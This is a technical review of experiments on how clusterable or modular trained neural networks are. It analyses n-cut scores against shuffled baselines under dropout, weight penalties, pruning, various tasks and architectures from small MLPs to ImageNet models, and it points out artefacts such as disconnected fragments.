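Two hidden neurons can pass two signals to two outputs in a separate or a mixed arrangement. In the separate arrangement, each neuron carries one signal and has one outgoing weight of 1. In the mixed arrangement, each neuron carries a blend of both signals and connects to both outputs, with weights of about 0.71 in absolute value that recover the original signals. The squared weights add up to 2 either way, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. Poisson noise, however, can add more loss in the mixed arrangement. If only the first signal is on, with a value of 1, the separate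 arrangement has one active neuron and an extra loss of σ², while the mixed arrangement has two neurons with activations of 0.71 and an extra loss of 1.41σ².

The advantage depends on the signals and on α. If both signals are on at once with a value of 1, the extra loss is 2σ² for the separate arrangement and 1.41σ² for the mixed one. With α = 2, the extra loss in a linear network is the same for both arrangements, and Qian and colleagues found no modules when they trained a linear network with such noise. Their nonlinear networks, whose neurons passed on positive sums unchanged and shrank negative ones to a tenth, did become modular with α = 2, but the nonlinearity prevented an exact derivation of why.

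The result is relevant to dropout, which at rate p changes an activation h by −h with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average squared change is therefore ph², which corresponds to α = 2. Qian and colleagues also trained their network with actual dropout at a rate of 5% and again obtained modular connections. This supports the idea that dropout can discourage connections between channels when neither's information is useful to the other. Every such connection adds noise, so it helps only if it reduces the error by more than the noise increases it.

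Filan and colleagues trained their image classifiers on MNIST with 50% dropout, which, with the usual rescaling, gives noise with 19 times the variance of 5% dropout. Stronger noise made Qian and colleagues' networks more modular but less accurate. Qian and colleagues did not test 50% dropout and, unlike Filan and colleagues, did not prune their networks or compare them with shuffled ones.

Most importantly, the network's task had four independent parts. Handwritten digit recognition has no known division into independent parts, and the noise can remove needless connections between channels only if the task allows separate channels. Even on the separable task, the amount of training data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of parts.

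The redundancy account is the simpler explanation for MNIST because it does not require the task to have parts. Both accounts could be true, but they make different predictions. If dropout mainly makes copies, neurons in the same group and layer should respond almost identically to every image. If it mainly removes connections between channels, those neurons should use the same inputs but may respond to them quite differently. Measuring the correlations between activations within the clusters of a pruned dropout network would help distinguish the two accounts.

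### Weight penalties

The argument about mixing suggests that an L2 penalty should do little to increase modularity, and it produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' networks. An L1 penalty made their networks very sparse but also made the eigenvalues of the Laplacian unstable, which left the number of groups unclear.

In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording expected an L1 penalty to raise modularity and an L2 penalty to do almost nothing, but they found that both raised it modestly. They noted that the two penalties left the trained networks about equally sparse, which may explain the similar effects. Also, the argument that mixing does not affect the L2 penalty holds strictly only for linear layers, and their networks used ReLU neurons.

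In Filan and colleagues' experiments, the penalties exposed a weakness in the n-cut. The pruned networks trained on MNIST with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.063, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.72, which means that only 23% of a typical group's connection weight went to other groups. It is much more likely that the shuffled networks had broken into fragments than that a random arrangement of these weights is highly modular and training somehow prevented this.

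### How fragments lower the n-cut

Suppose a pixel and a hidden neuron share a connection of weight 0.5, and all their other connections together weigh 0.01. As a group, they have a volume of 1.01, and the connections leaving the group weigh 0.01, so their term in the n-cut is about 0.01, compared with about 0.75 for a typical group in a pruned MLP. The pair contains 2 of the network's 1,818 neurons, but its term counts as much as that of a group with hundreds.

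Now suppose that the network has m such fragments and no other structure. The best division gives each fragment a group of its own, which adds almost nothing to the score, and divides the rest of the network into the remaining k − m groups. Dividing a structureless graph into k − m groups scores about k − m − 1. With 12 groups, the n-cut is therefore about

11 − m

The score is about 11 with no fragments, about 8 with three, and close to zero with eleven. In the last case, the algorithm puts the whole working part of the network in a single group.

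The spectral algorithm finds fragments easily. A completely disconnected fragment has an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero whose entries are nonzero only on the fragment. If we scale every eigenvector to length 1, this one has entries of 0.71 on a fragment of two neurons, while an eigenvector spread evenly over 1,800 neurons has entries of about 0.02. The fragment's neurons therefore lie far from the others in the embedding, and k-means tends to put them in their own group.

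Each term of the n-cut is a ratio, so neurons whose weights are all around one millionth can still form an excellent group if their connections to the rest of the network are even smaller. These neurons may have almost no influence on the output. Weight penalties are likely to produce them, because the penalties push every weight that isn't needed for the task toward zero. Filan and colleagues removed neurons with no connections at all, but this doesn't exclude neurons that keep a few tiny weights.

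### Reading the L1 result

The formula gives about eight fragments for the shuffled copies of the L1 networks (11 − 2.72 = 8.3). The starting value of 11 is too high, however, because a pruned graph is easier to divide than a dense one. The shuffled copies of ordinary pruned MNIST networks score about 9.2, and each additional group raises their score by about 0.9. Using these figures instead gives about seven fragments. Both estimates are inferred from the averages and could be checked by counting the connected parts of the shuffled graphs.

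An L1 penalty probably leaves few substantial weights, and training may concentrate them on a small set of neurons. Shuffling spreads them over the whole layer, which would explain why it can break up a network that was in one piece. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 substantial weights remain between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. If training has packed them between 20 neurons on each side, three quarters of the possible connections among those neurons exist, and the graph is dense and hard to divide. After a shuffle, the same 300 weights connect neurons chosen from all 256 on each side, so each neuron has on average only about one substantial connection to the next layer. In the middle of the network, about three of the 300 connections would then join two neurons that have no other substantial connections, and there would be some larger fragments as well. A few fragments per layer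 are therefore to be expected when the weights are this sparse.

This reading also explains why the trained networks' score of 10.063 is higher than any pruned network's in the MNIST table, because a small, dense core would score close to 11. A milder form of the same concentration might explain why some CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their shuffled versions, although nobody appears to have tested this.

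The high score could also arise if the algorithm split off ten or so single neurons and left the rest together. Each single neuron would contribute 1 to the n-cut, for a total of about 10. A failure of the eigenvector solver could cause this, and such a failure is plausible because Qian and colleagues saw unstable eigenvalues with an L1 penalty. The sizes of the 12 groups would show which explanation is right.

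In either case, the comparison with shuffled networks no longer works for these networks. A trained network with strong, meaningful groups could easily score 6, which is worse than the 2.72 that shuffled copies score because of fragments. The test would therefore give a p-value near 1 whether or not training had produced groups.

The reverse error is more dangerous because it looks like a positive result. If a trained network has one fragment and its shuffles have none, its n-cut at k = 12 will be about 0.9 lower than theirs. That gap is as large as the one for pruned MNIST networks with dropout, and it would easily be significant even if the rest of the network had no groups.

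### Retraining the L2 networks

Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero, which by the formula requires about eleven fragments. The researchers discarded these networks and trained replacements.

Excluding networks that broke into disconnected pieces is understandable, since a network that has lost eleven small pieces has not become twelve modules. But the published L2 averages therefore understate how often an L2 penalty leads to a very low n-cut, and they make the runs look more consistent than they were. A count such as "5 out of 5" also means something different when it includes only networks that passed this filter.

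The filter also biases the p-value. It replaces trained networks with very low scores but keeps shuffled copies with equally low scores, so a trained network is less likely to rank first than the 1 in 51 chance used in the test. This bias works against finding clusterability, so it makes a nonsignificant result harder to interpret but does not undermine a significant one.

A more serious problem is that the filter catches only extreme cases, while fragments can distort a score without bringing it to zero. A network with two fragments would score about 9 instead of 11, so it would look unusually clusterable and would not be retrained. It would be safer to remove small fragments from the trained network and every shuffled copy by the same rule before clustering. Researchers who prefer to retrain should at least report how many networks they replaced.

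### Checking for fragments

The quickest way to check whether a clustering really divides the network is to look at the size of each group, both in neurons and in total connection weight. Twelve groups of 100 to 200 neurons each are a real division of the standard MLP, but a clustering is not, regardless of its n-cut, if it has eleven groups of two or three neurons and one of nearly 1,800.

Counting connected components finds the parts of the graph that have no edges between them. The count is fast and exact, but a single weight of one billionth is enough to join two components. Repeating the count after removing all weights below some small fraction of the layer's average is therefore useful. If the number of components rises sharply, some fragments were connected to the rest of the graph only by negligible weights.

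A researcher can detect these nearly disconnected parts from eigenvalues near zero, which the clustering algorithm already computes, without setting a threshold on the weights. But the eigenvalues do not indicate how large the parts are, so the researcher still has to check the group sizes. In Qian and colleagues' networks, four eigenvalues near zero corresponded to the four channels the task required. In a network trained with an L1 penalty, four such eigenvalues could instead correspond to three stray pairs and one group containing everything else.

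Varying the number of groups, k, provides another check. A clean fragment lowers the n-cut by about the same amount at any k, and at k = 2 it brings the n-cut close to zero because the best division cuts the fragment off. Structure that runs through the whole network should instead produce a gap that grows with k.

The pruned dropout networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* pass this check. On MNIST, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.20 at 4 groups, 0.49 at 7 and 0.73 at 10. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.29, 0.58 and 0.88. A fragment would have produced a gap of about 0.9 at 4 groups. At 2 groups, the average score was above 0.3 on both datasets, far from zero. Fragments are therefore very unlikely to explain the effect of dropout, although a single fragment could have produced a gap of the same size at 12 groups.

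## Whether clusterability follows learning and the structure of the task

Training might make a network clusterable just by adjusting its weights many times, whatever the data, or it might do so only when the network learns something. To distinguish these possibilities, Filan and colleagues trained their standard MLP on noise images with random pixel brightnesses and random labels from 0 to 9. The network could reduce its error only by memorizing individual images.

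### Learning and memorizing noise

Networks trained on 60,000 noise images with the usual schedule got about 10% of the training labels right, no better than guessing. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 did not help. Filan and colleagues then made the task easier by cutting the set to 3,000 images, training for 100 passes before pruning and 100 during it, and keeping the images in the same order on every pass. With these changes, every network trained without dropout memorized all the labels.

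The table gives average n-cuts for ten networks in each condition. The shuffled copies are of the pruned networks.

| Noise images | Dropout | Training accuracy | Before pruning | After pruning | Shuffled | Lower than all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000, usual schedule | No | 10% | 10.289 | 9.336 | 9.326 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, usual schedule | Yes | 10% | 10.266 | 9.312 | 9.316 | 0 of 10 |
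| 60,000, 1,000 passes | No | 10% | 10.267 | 9.332 | 9.331 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, 1,000 passes | Yes | 10% | 10.274 | 9.299 | 9.305 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000, memorizable | No | 100% | 10.093 | 8.746 | 9.154 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000, memorizable | Yes | 21% | 10.221 | 8.82 | 8.984 | 6 of 10 |

Before pruning, the networks that learned nothing scored the same as untrained networks (10.2 to 10.4), and after pruning they scored the same as their shuffled copies. The number of weight updates cannot explain the difference, because the memorizing networks were the only clusterable ones and received the fewest updates. With 128 images per update, they received about 4,800, compared with about 19,000 for the networks on the usual schedule and more than 460,000 for those trained for 1,000 passes.

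With dropout, memorization mostly failed, yet six of the ten networks still had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Average accuracy was 21%, so at most one of the ten can have scored 100%, and at least five of these six must have scored lower. However, the networks may have memorized more of the noise than the 21% figure suggests. On MNIST, the dropout networks scored lower on their training images (96.7%) than on the test images (97.9%), which suggests that the software measured training accuracy with dropout switched on.

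The earlier version of these experiments, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, used 4 groups instead of 12 and gave less clear results. After 1,000 training passes on unlearnable noise, one of ten networks without dropout and three of ten with it had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, although their accuracy was still 10%. The preprint called this result "somewhat ambiguous". In the memorization experiment, three of the ten dropout networks also had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, with an average accuracy of only 11%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because even if each network had a 1 in 33 chance of meeting this criterion, three or more would meet it in only about 0.3% of such groups of ten.

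The two versions also disagree about networks before pruning. At 4 groups, the networks that had memorized the noise averaged 2.464, slightly above the range for untrained networks (2.3 to 2.45). At 12 groups, they averaged 10.093, slightly below the corresponding range for untrained networks. Both versions report ten passes out of ten for pruned networks that fully memorized their images, so the evidence that learning makes a network more clusterable is much stronger for pruned networks than for unpruned ones.

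These results weaken the case that clusters correspond to parts of a task. The gap between the memorizing networks and their shuffles was 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for pruned networks that had learned to read digits. Random labels have no sub-problems in common. A network might still use different neurons for different images, but nothing in the data favors one way of grouping the images over another. Clusterability in these networks seems to require learning, but not a task with natural parts.

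### Two pictures side by side

Training on a task with natural parts could still make networks more clusterable than training on a task without them. Filan and colleagues hypothesized that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things independently, and they designed several datasets to test this.

The "halves" datasets put two MNIST digits next to each other, each squeezed to half its width so that the pair fits into 28 by 28 pixels. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class, and the network has to name it. In the "diff" version, the digits are chosen independently and the label is their sum modulo 10, so a 7 next to a 5 has the label 2. A network could solve this by recognizing each digit with separate neurons and combining the results in its later layers. Filan and colleagues made the same datasets from Fashion-MNIST, using each clothing type's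 class number in place of the digit.

Networks trained on sums were predicted to be more clusterable. The table shows averages for five networks in each condition, all trained without dropout.

| Dataset | Task | Pruned | Trained | Shuffled | Gap | Lower than all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same | No | 10.041 | 10.104 | 0.06 | 2 of 5 | 99.3% |
| MNIST | Sum | No | 9.874 | 10.312 | 0.44 | 5 of 5 | 92.6% |
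| MNIST | Same | Yes | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Sum | Yes | 8.460 | 9.181 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 94.0% |
| Fashion | Same | No | 9.782 | 9.919 | 0.14 | 4 of 5 | 94.0% |
| Fashion | Sum | No | 9.881 | 10.246 | 0.37 | 5 of 5 | 71.6% |
| Fashion | Same | Yes | 8.447 | 8.800 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 94.7% |
| Fashion | Sum | Yes | 8.637 | 9.046 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 | 72.4% |

The gap is larger for sums in all four comparisons, and all 20 networks trained on sums had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on matching pairs. But the sum task lowered the n-cut itself only on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it raised the n-cut slightly, and the gap grew because the n-cuts of the shuffled copies rose more. In the pruned Fashion-MNIST networks, the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and training on ordinary single pictures of clothing also gave a gap of 0.35.

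In reply to a newsletter's summary of the paper, Filan said he found the paired-image results less conclusive than the summary implied. He noted that the sum task raised relative but not absolute clusterability in the MLPs.

The comparison between the two tasks also has two problems. First, matching pairs allow parallel processing too, though they don't require it. A network can ignore one of the pictures, or it can process both separately and add up the evidence for each class. Second, the sum task is much harder. After pruning, the MNIST sum networks got 100% of the training images right but only 94% of the test images, so they had partly memorized their training set. Memorizing noise was enough to produce a gap of 0.41, so memorization, rather than a division between left and right, may explain some of the gap in the sum networks.

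The size of the gap does not show whether the network has split into one half for each picture. Splitting an otherwise structureless network into two unconnected halves would lower its n-cut by about 1, for the same reason that a single fragment does. The gap here is 0.72, but networks trained on single MNIST digits with dropout reached 0.90 without a second picture. A more direct test would be to check whether the left and right pixels fall into different groups, as Clune and colleagues did for the two sides of their artificial retina.

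### Two pictures in separate channels

Side-by-side pictures suit an MLP better than a CNN, because a CNN's filters slide over the whole image and treat both halves alike. For the small CNN, Filan and colleagues therefore put the two pictures in separate input channels, like the color channels of a photograph, and called the results the "stack" datasets. The labels followed the same rules as before.

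The effect was weak but mostly in the predicted direction. The sum task lowered the average n-cut in all four comparisons, by between 0.12 and 0.38. Four of the 20 networks trained on sums beat all their shuffles, while none of the 20 trained on matching pairs did. All four were unpruned, and three were trained on pictures of clothing. If each network had a 1 in 51 chance of beating all its shuffles, four or more successes in 20 would be very unlikely, so the sum task probably had some effect. But the average gaps between the unpruned sum networks and their shuffles were only about 0.04, and three of the four pruned conditions had higher n-cuts than their shuffles.

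The graph of a CNN also leaves out the input channels, where the two pictures are still separate, and the fully connected layers, where much of the addition of the two classes probably happens. The graph can show a division between the pictures only if that division continues through the hidden convolutional layers. Small CNNs mostly failed the shuffle test on ordinary images too, so the weak result may be due more to the architecture than to the task.

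### Computing 512 polynomials at once

The largest gaps came from a task without images. The network receives two random numbers, x and y, and has to compute 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is a sum of terms chosen from the nine products xᵃyᵇ, where a and b are each 0, 1 or 2. Including or omitting each term gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each non-constant term appears in 256 of the outputs, so a network could compute the terms in separate groups of neurons and add them up at the end.

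| Weight penalty | Pruned | Trained | Shuffled | Gap | Lower than all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 9.808 | 10.187 | 0.38 | 5 of 5 |
| None | Yes | 8.009 | 9.301 | 1.29 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.210 | 9.278 | 0.07 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 6.665 | 8.468 | 1.80 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 8.115 | 9.867 | 1.75 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.438 | 9.800 | 1.36 | 5 of 5 |

In all, 28 of the 30 networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. The results with penalties are the most surprising, because on MNIST none of the networks trained with an L1 penalty and only four of the ten trained with an L2 penalty beat all their shuffles. Part of the reason for the difference is that the shuffled copies of the pruned L1 networks probably split into disconnected pieces on MNIST but did not here.

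This is good evidence that the task affects the clusters, but the clusters need not correspond to separately computed terms. The task gives every polynomial a twin that differs from it only by the constant 1. The bias of the output neuron can supply that constant, and biases are not in the graph, so both twins can use the same weights. With an L2 penalty on the weights, the best weights for the twins are identical once the last hidden layer is fixed. More generally, polynomials that share most of their terms need similar weights. The output layer therefore contains many near-copies, which could lower the n-cut even if the hidden layers mixed all the terms. How much the twins contribute to the gap is unknown.

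The outputs also differ in scale. The term x²y² varies much more than x or y, so outputs that include it probably need larger weights. The resulting differences in total weight between outputs could explain part of the gap.

### Mixing digits with lines

Filan and colleagues initially hypothesized that different regions of a network process different types of input. To test this, they created a dataset called LINES, which contains images of white vertical lines on a black background, each labeled by its number of lines. They mixed it with MNIST in two ways. In the overlapping mixture, every class contains images of both kinds. In the separate mixture, the line images make up classes 0 to 4 and the digits make up classes 5 to 9.

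If a network used one region for digits and another for lines, it should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone. The table shows average n-cuts for five pruned networks in each condition.

| Training data | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST only | 8.880 | 8.350 |
| LINES only | 7.361 | 6.85 |
| Overlapping mixture | 7.955 | 6.933 |
| Separate mixture | 8.26 | 7.779 |

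Networks trained on either mixture scored between those trained on the two original datasets, with and without dropout, which contradicts the hypothesis. The result for the separate mixture is especially hard to reconcile with it. The two kinds of image never share a class, so a network could keep them apart through to the outputs, yet networks trained on this mixture were less clusterable than those trained on the overlapping one. One possible reason is that both kinds of image use the same pixels. In the halves datasets, each picture has its own pixels, so a division can begin at the input layer.

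The low score for LINES alone suggests that simple regularities in the images can matter more than the number of sub-tasks. If each line runs the full height of the image, all 28 pixels in a column always have the same value. Training then changes the weights from those pixels to any given neuron by the same amount, so those weights become nearly equal. This could produce clusters in the input layer even if different groups of neurons don't specialize in different sub-tasks.

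Filan and colleagues cautioned that the LINES images are artificial. Networks trained on them with dropout classified 91% of the training images correctly but only 30% of the test images. The comparison also uses only absolute n-cuts, so it does not show how much of the difference between datasets comes from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement.

### Later tests of modular tasks

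In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested the link between tasks and connections more directly, using tasks whose parts are known exactly. They began with a logical function of four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. They trained small MLPs until the networks computed the function perfectly. They then measured how strongly each input was connected to each output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. Unlike the n-cut, this measure doesn't change when a hidden neuron is rescaled.

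Networks with one hidden layer had clearly weaker connections between unrelated inputs and outputs than between related ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, at any of the three widths tested. They learned a task with two independent parts perfectly, but their weights did not separate the parts. The networks that Qian and colleagues trained without noise on four unrelated functions did not separate the functions either.

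Pruning made the two parts of the task visible in the connections of deeper networks too. Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the network until further pruning would have lowered its accuracy. They then trained networks to name two MNIST digits placed together, with ten outputs for each digit. They removed as many hidden neurons as possible before removing weights, and required the pruned networks to keep an accuracy of 99%. In 33 of 36 trials, the result was two completely separate modules.

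This is a much cleaner division than any in the halves experiments, but the task is also easier to divide because each digit has its own outputs, so the two halves of the network never need to exchange information. In a harder task, three outputs each depended on the values of two digits. The method usually found the three output modules, but it reliably found separate modules for the two digits only in deeper networks, and it often put the middle layers into a single module. The sum task in the halves dataset is similar to this harder task because it also requires the network to combine the two digits.

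Soligo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they penalized connections in networks that learned to move around a grid. As they raised the penalty, separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement appeared consistently in two of their three environments. In the third, some networks instead disconnected one of the possible actions. Raising the penalty too far ruined performance.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (October 2026) reported an experiment similar to the polynomial task. They trained MLPs to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, with separate outputs for each. They removed weights one at a time and measured how much each removal changed each answer. From this they computed a score that is higher when each important weight mainly affects one answer. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer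 weight matrices, the median score over 30 networks was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. The matrix closest to the inputs remained much less specialized. An L2 penalty had a weaker effect in the deeper layers than an L1 penalty of the same strength.

This score measures what the weights do, so it doesn't show whether the same networks would have low n-cuts. But the results suggest that pressure to use few weights can make parts of a network specialize when the task has several distinct outputs. They also suggest that specialization develops mainly near those outputs, which fits the suspicion that the output layer accounts for much of the clusterability in the polynomial networks.

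### How well the parallel-computation hypothesis holds up

The evidence best supports the hypothesis for networks whose training favors few connections and whose tasks have separate inputs or outputs. The polynomial networks, the MNIST sum networks and the later pruning experiments all fit it. The hypothesis does not explain clusterability in general, because networks that memorized noise were clusterable without any sub-tasks and the line-and-digit mixtures did not have the predicted low scores. On current evidence, we cannot assume that a clusterable network performs separate computations.

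Even a real division in the weights may be too weak to make the groups specialize. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how separate the modules were in simple networks and found that they specialized in different sub-tasks only when the separation was extreme. The groups in the pruned MNIST sum networks are far less separated than that, since about 70% of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups.

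A network can also perform separate computations without using separate groups of neurons. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for separate sets of weights instead, by freezing a trained network and learning which weights a given subtask needed. In CNNs trained to classify images, it found weights needed for only one class, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy on that class. Two such sets of weights can connect the same neurons, and then no grouping of neurons would separate them.

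Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked at combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. They studied recurrent networks, which process their inputs over time, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they tested whether disabling one part of the network would harm only the first task and disabling another part would harm only the second. In networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, their index of this separation was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons. The index rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the network's activations, so that each part was a set of directions and each direction was a weighted combination of many neurons. It rose to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear transformations.

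The index was already 0.59 for sets of neurons in networks with softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU. This is somewhat reassuring for Filan and colleagues' method, because ReLU networks may be more likely to use separate neurons for separate computations. But a high n-cut in a network trained on two tasks would still not show that the network computes them together.

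## How architecture changes the result

Most of the MLPs were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and pruning widened the gap. When Filan and colleagues repeated the experiments with a small CNN, neither result held.

### Small convolutional networks

The CNN had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. It learned both datasets at least as well as the MLPs, with test accuracies of about 99% on MNIST and 90% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST, so poor learning can't explain a lack of clusters. The table gives the average n-cut for five networks in each condition, and how many of the five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

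| Dataset | Training | Unpruned | Shuffled | Beat all | Pruned | Shuffled | Beat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain | 10.687 | 10.673 | 0 | 10.462 | 10.034 | 0 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 10.688 | 10.698 | 0 | 10.267 | 10.073 | 0 |
| MNIST | L1 | 10.31 | 5.30 | 0 | 9.31 | 3.05 | 0 |
| MNIST | L2 | 8.050 | 10.252 | 5 | 10.754 | 9.764 | 0 |
| Fashion | Plain | 10.643 | 10.671 | 1 | 10.377 | 10.060 | 0 |
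| Fashion | Dropout | 10.615 | 10.646 | 2 | 9.974 | 9.951 | 0 |
| Fashion | L1 | 9.98 | 7.49 | 0 | 10.28 | 8.62 | 0 |
| Fashion | L2 | 9.303 | 10.578 | 5 | 10.445 | 9.976 | 0 |

Without a weight penalty, only 3 of the 20 unpruned networks and none of the 20 pruned ones were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Higher scores mean less clusterable networks, and after pruning the plain MNIST networks scored 0.43 above their shuffled copies, about 11 standard deviations. The corresponding MLPs scored 0.30 below theirs.

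Pruning also removes a smaller share of the edges from a CNN's graph than from an MLP's. An edge between two channels in a CNN sums nine weights, so it disappears only if pruning removes all nine. If the zeros fell at random, setting 90% of the weights to zero would remove only 39% of the CNN's edges (0.9⁹), whereas in an MLP it removes 90%. This probably explains why pruning lowered the scores of the shuffled copies less in the CNN (by 0.64) than in the MLP (by 0.98).

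The paper doesn't explain why the trained CNNs clustered less well than their shuffles. One possibility is that pruning strips some channels of most of their weights and leaves others nearly intact. The surviving edges would then form a dense core that is hard to divide, and shuffling would spread them out again. The degrees of the channels would show whether this happened.

Dropout lowered the scores of the pruned CNNs, but not below those of their shuffles. The dropout rate was only 25% in the convolutional layers, compared with 50% in the MLPs. If dropout lowers scores by making neurons near-copies of one another, it may also have less effect in a CNN, because neighboring positions in a channel's map already carry much the same information.

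Only the L2 penalty gave a clear positive result. Before pruning, all ten networks trained with it had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, and the gap on MNIST (2.20) was more than twice the gap for pruned MNIST MLPs trained with dropout (0.90). But fragments could also produce this gap. Each fragment lowers the n-cut by roughly 1, so about two per network would be enough on MNIST and about one on Fashion-MNIST. Filan and colleagues had already found such fragments in some MLPs trained with the same penalty.

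The results after pruning make fragments the more likely explanation. The L2 networks' scores rose by 2.70 on MNIST and 1.14 on Fashion-MNIST, and their advantage over the shuffled networks disappeared. Real groups should survive pruning, because the weakest connections would mostly be those between groups. But channels that the penalty had pushed close to zero would lose all their weights and drop out of the graph, so their low scores would no longer count. However, the networks trained for another ten passes during pruning and could have lost real groups in that time. The sizes of the 12 groups before pruning would show which explanation is correct.

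The L1 results are largely inconclusive. As with the MLPs, the very low scores of some shuffled copies suggest that shuffling broke them into fragments.

### Deeper networks on color photographs

Filan and colleagues next tried a larger network, a VGG, on CIFAR-10. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers with small filters. This one has 13 convolutional layers, which widen from 64 channels to 512, and it classified between 87% and 91% of the test images correctly.

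Before training, these networks had n-cuts between 8.45 and 8.63, compared with about 10.9 for the small CNN. Depth can account for the whole difference. If we divide the 13 layers into six blocks of two or three neighboring layers, much of each block's connection weight stays inside the block. Splitting each block in two at random then gives 12 groups, with an n-cut of 8.5 if every pair of adjacent layers has the same total weight. The n-cut is about 8.6 if we use the actual layer widths and the usual size of the starting weights. Splitting by depth doesn't help in a network with only three layers.

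A deep network can therefore have a much lower n-cut than a shallow one before training, so a comparison of two architectures' absolute n-cuts mostly reflects differences in their shapes.

The table shows the results after training, again with five networks in each condition.

| Training | Unpruned | Shuffled | Beat all | Pruned | Shuffled | Beat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.189 | 3.819 | 0 | 8.133 | 3.603 | 0 |
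| Dropout | 8.844 | 8.283 | 0 | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 |
| L1 | 5.294 | 2.074 | 0 | 4.701 | 0.741 | 0 |
| L2 | 8.548 | 2.104 | 0 | 8.701 | 1.730 | 0 |
| Dropout and L2 | 8.355 | 8.246 | 1 | 6.135 | 7.994 | 4 |

Only pruned networks trained with dropout passed the test reliably, and just one of the 40 networks in the other conditions passed. But the gap was large in the networks that did pass. With dropout alone, 53% of a typical group's connection weight went to other groups, compared with 66% in the shuffled copies. This is nearly twice the gap in the pruned MNIST MLPs trained with dropout.

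Dropout changed the scores of the shuffled networks more than those of the trained networks. Among the pruned networks, it lowered the trained score by 1.79, from 8.133 to 6.341, and raised the shuffled score by 4.37, from 3.603 to 7.977. Lower scores mean more clusterable networks, and neither change alone would have brought the trained score below the shuffled score. Dropout therefore makes VGG networks more clusterable relative to shuffled networks, but mostly because the shuffled score rises.

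A baseline of 3.6 suggests that the shuffled copies of the plain networks had broken into fragments. Batch normalization may be partly responsible. In the graph, a channel's incoming weights are divided by the standard deviation of its activations, so a channel that hardly ever varies has enormous incoming edges. In the trained network these edges all meet at that channel, but shuffling scatters them, and any two channels joined by one would make an excellent group by themselves. Dropout might prevent this by making the network use channels that would otherwise be idle. Examining the largest edges could test this conjecture.

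The positive result needs the same check, because two fragments in each trained network could produce a gap of 1.64. The scores of the shuffled copies also varied about five times as much as they did for the MLPs. Without the group sizes, it isn't clear that the VGG networks divide into 12 substantial parts.

### Published ImageNet models

Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. They did not prune these networks or change their training, so the results are more relevant to networks people use. They compared each network with 100 shuffled copies. The last column gives the gap as a share of a typical group's connection weight.

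| Network | Trained | Shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | p-value | Gap/12, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

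All six passed, but the gaps differ greatly in size. ResNet-34's score is less than 1% below the average for its shuffled versions, yet that gap is about 57 standard deviations. ResNet-50 also has a tiny gap and a very large Z-score.

The shuffled scores vary very little, possibly because the algorithm divides ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 almost entirely by depth. Each network has more than 30 convolutional layers, so all 12 groups can be blocks of neighboring layers, and a division into whole layers scores exactly the same in every shuffled copy. A trained network could then score better than all its shuffles just because a few channels fit slightly better in the next block. That structure would be much less interesting than groups that run side by side through the network. Listing the layers that each group covers would show which structure the networks have.

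The shuffled scores also fall as the networks get deeper, as expected if depth sets their general level. For VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, the simple calculation with equal layer weights predicts 7.67, and the shuffled networks average 7.655. For VGG-16, it predicts 8.5, somewhat above the shuffled average of 8.213. The calculation is less accurate for the ResNets, which all score higher than it predicts.

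Inception-V3 has the lowest score of the six, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Each of its blocks sends the image through several parallel branches with filters of different sizes, then stacks their outputs. Channels in different branches aren't connected until the branches merge, so the design itself leaves gaps in the graph. The network's many layers probably lower the score further. The shuffled copies averaged 2.938, only 1% above the trained network's score, so almost none of the low score comes from how training arranged the weights.

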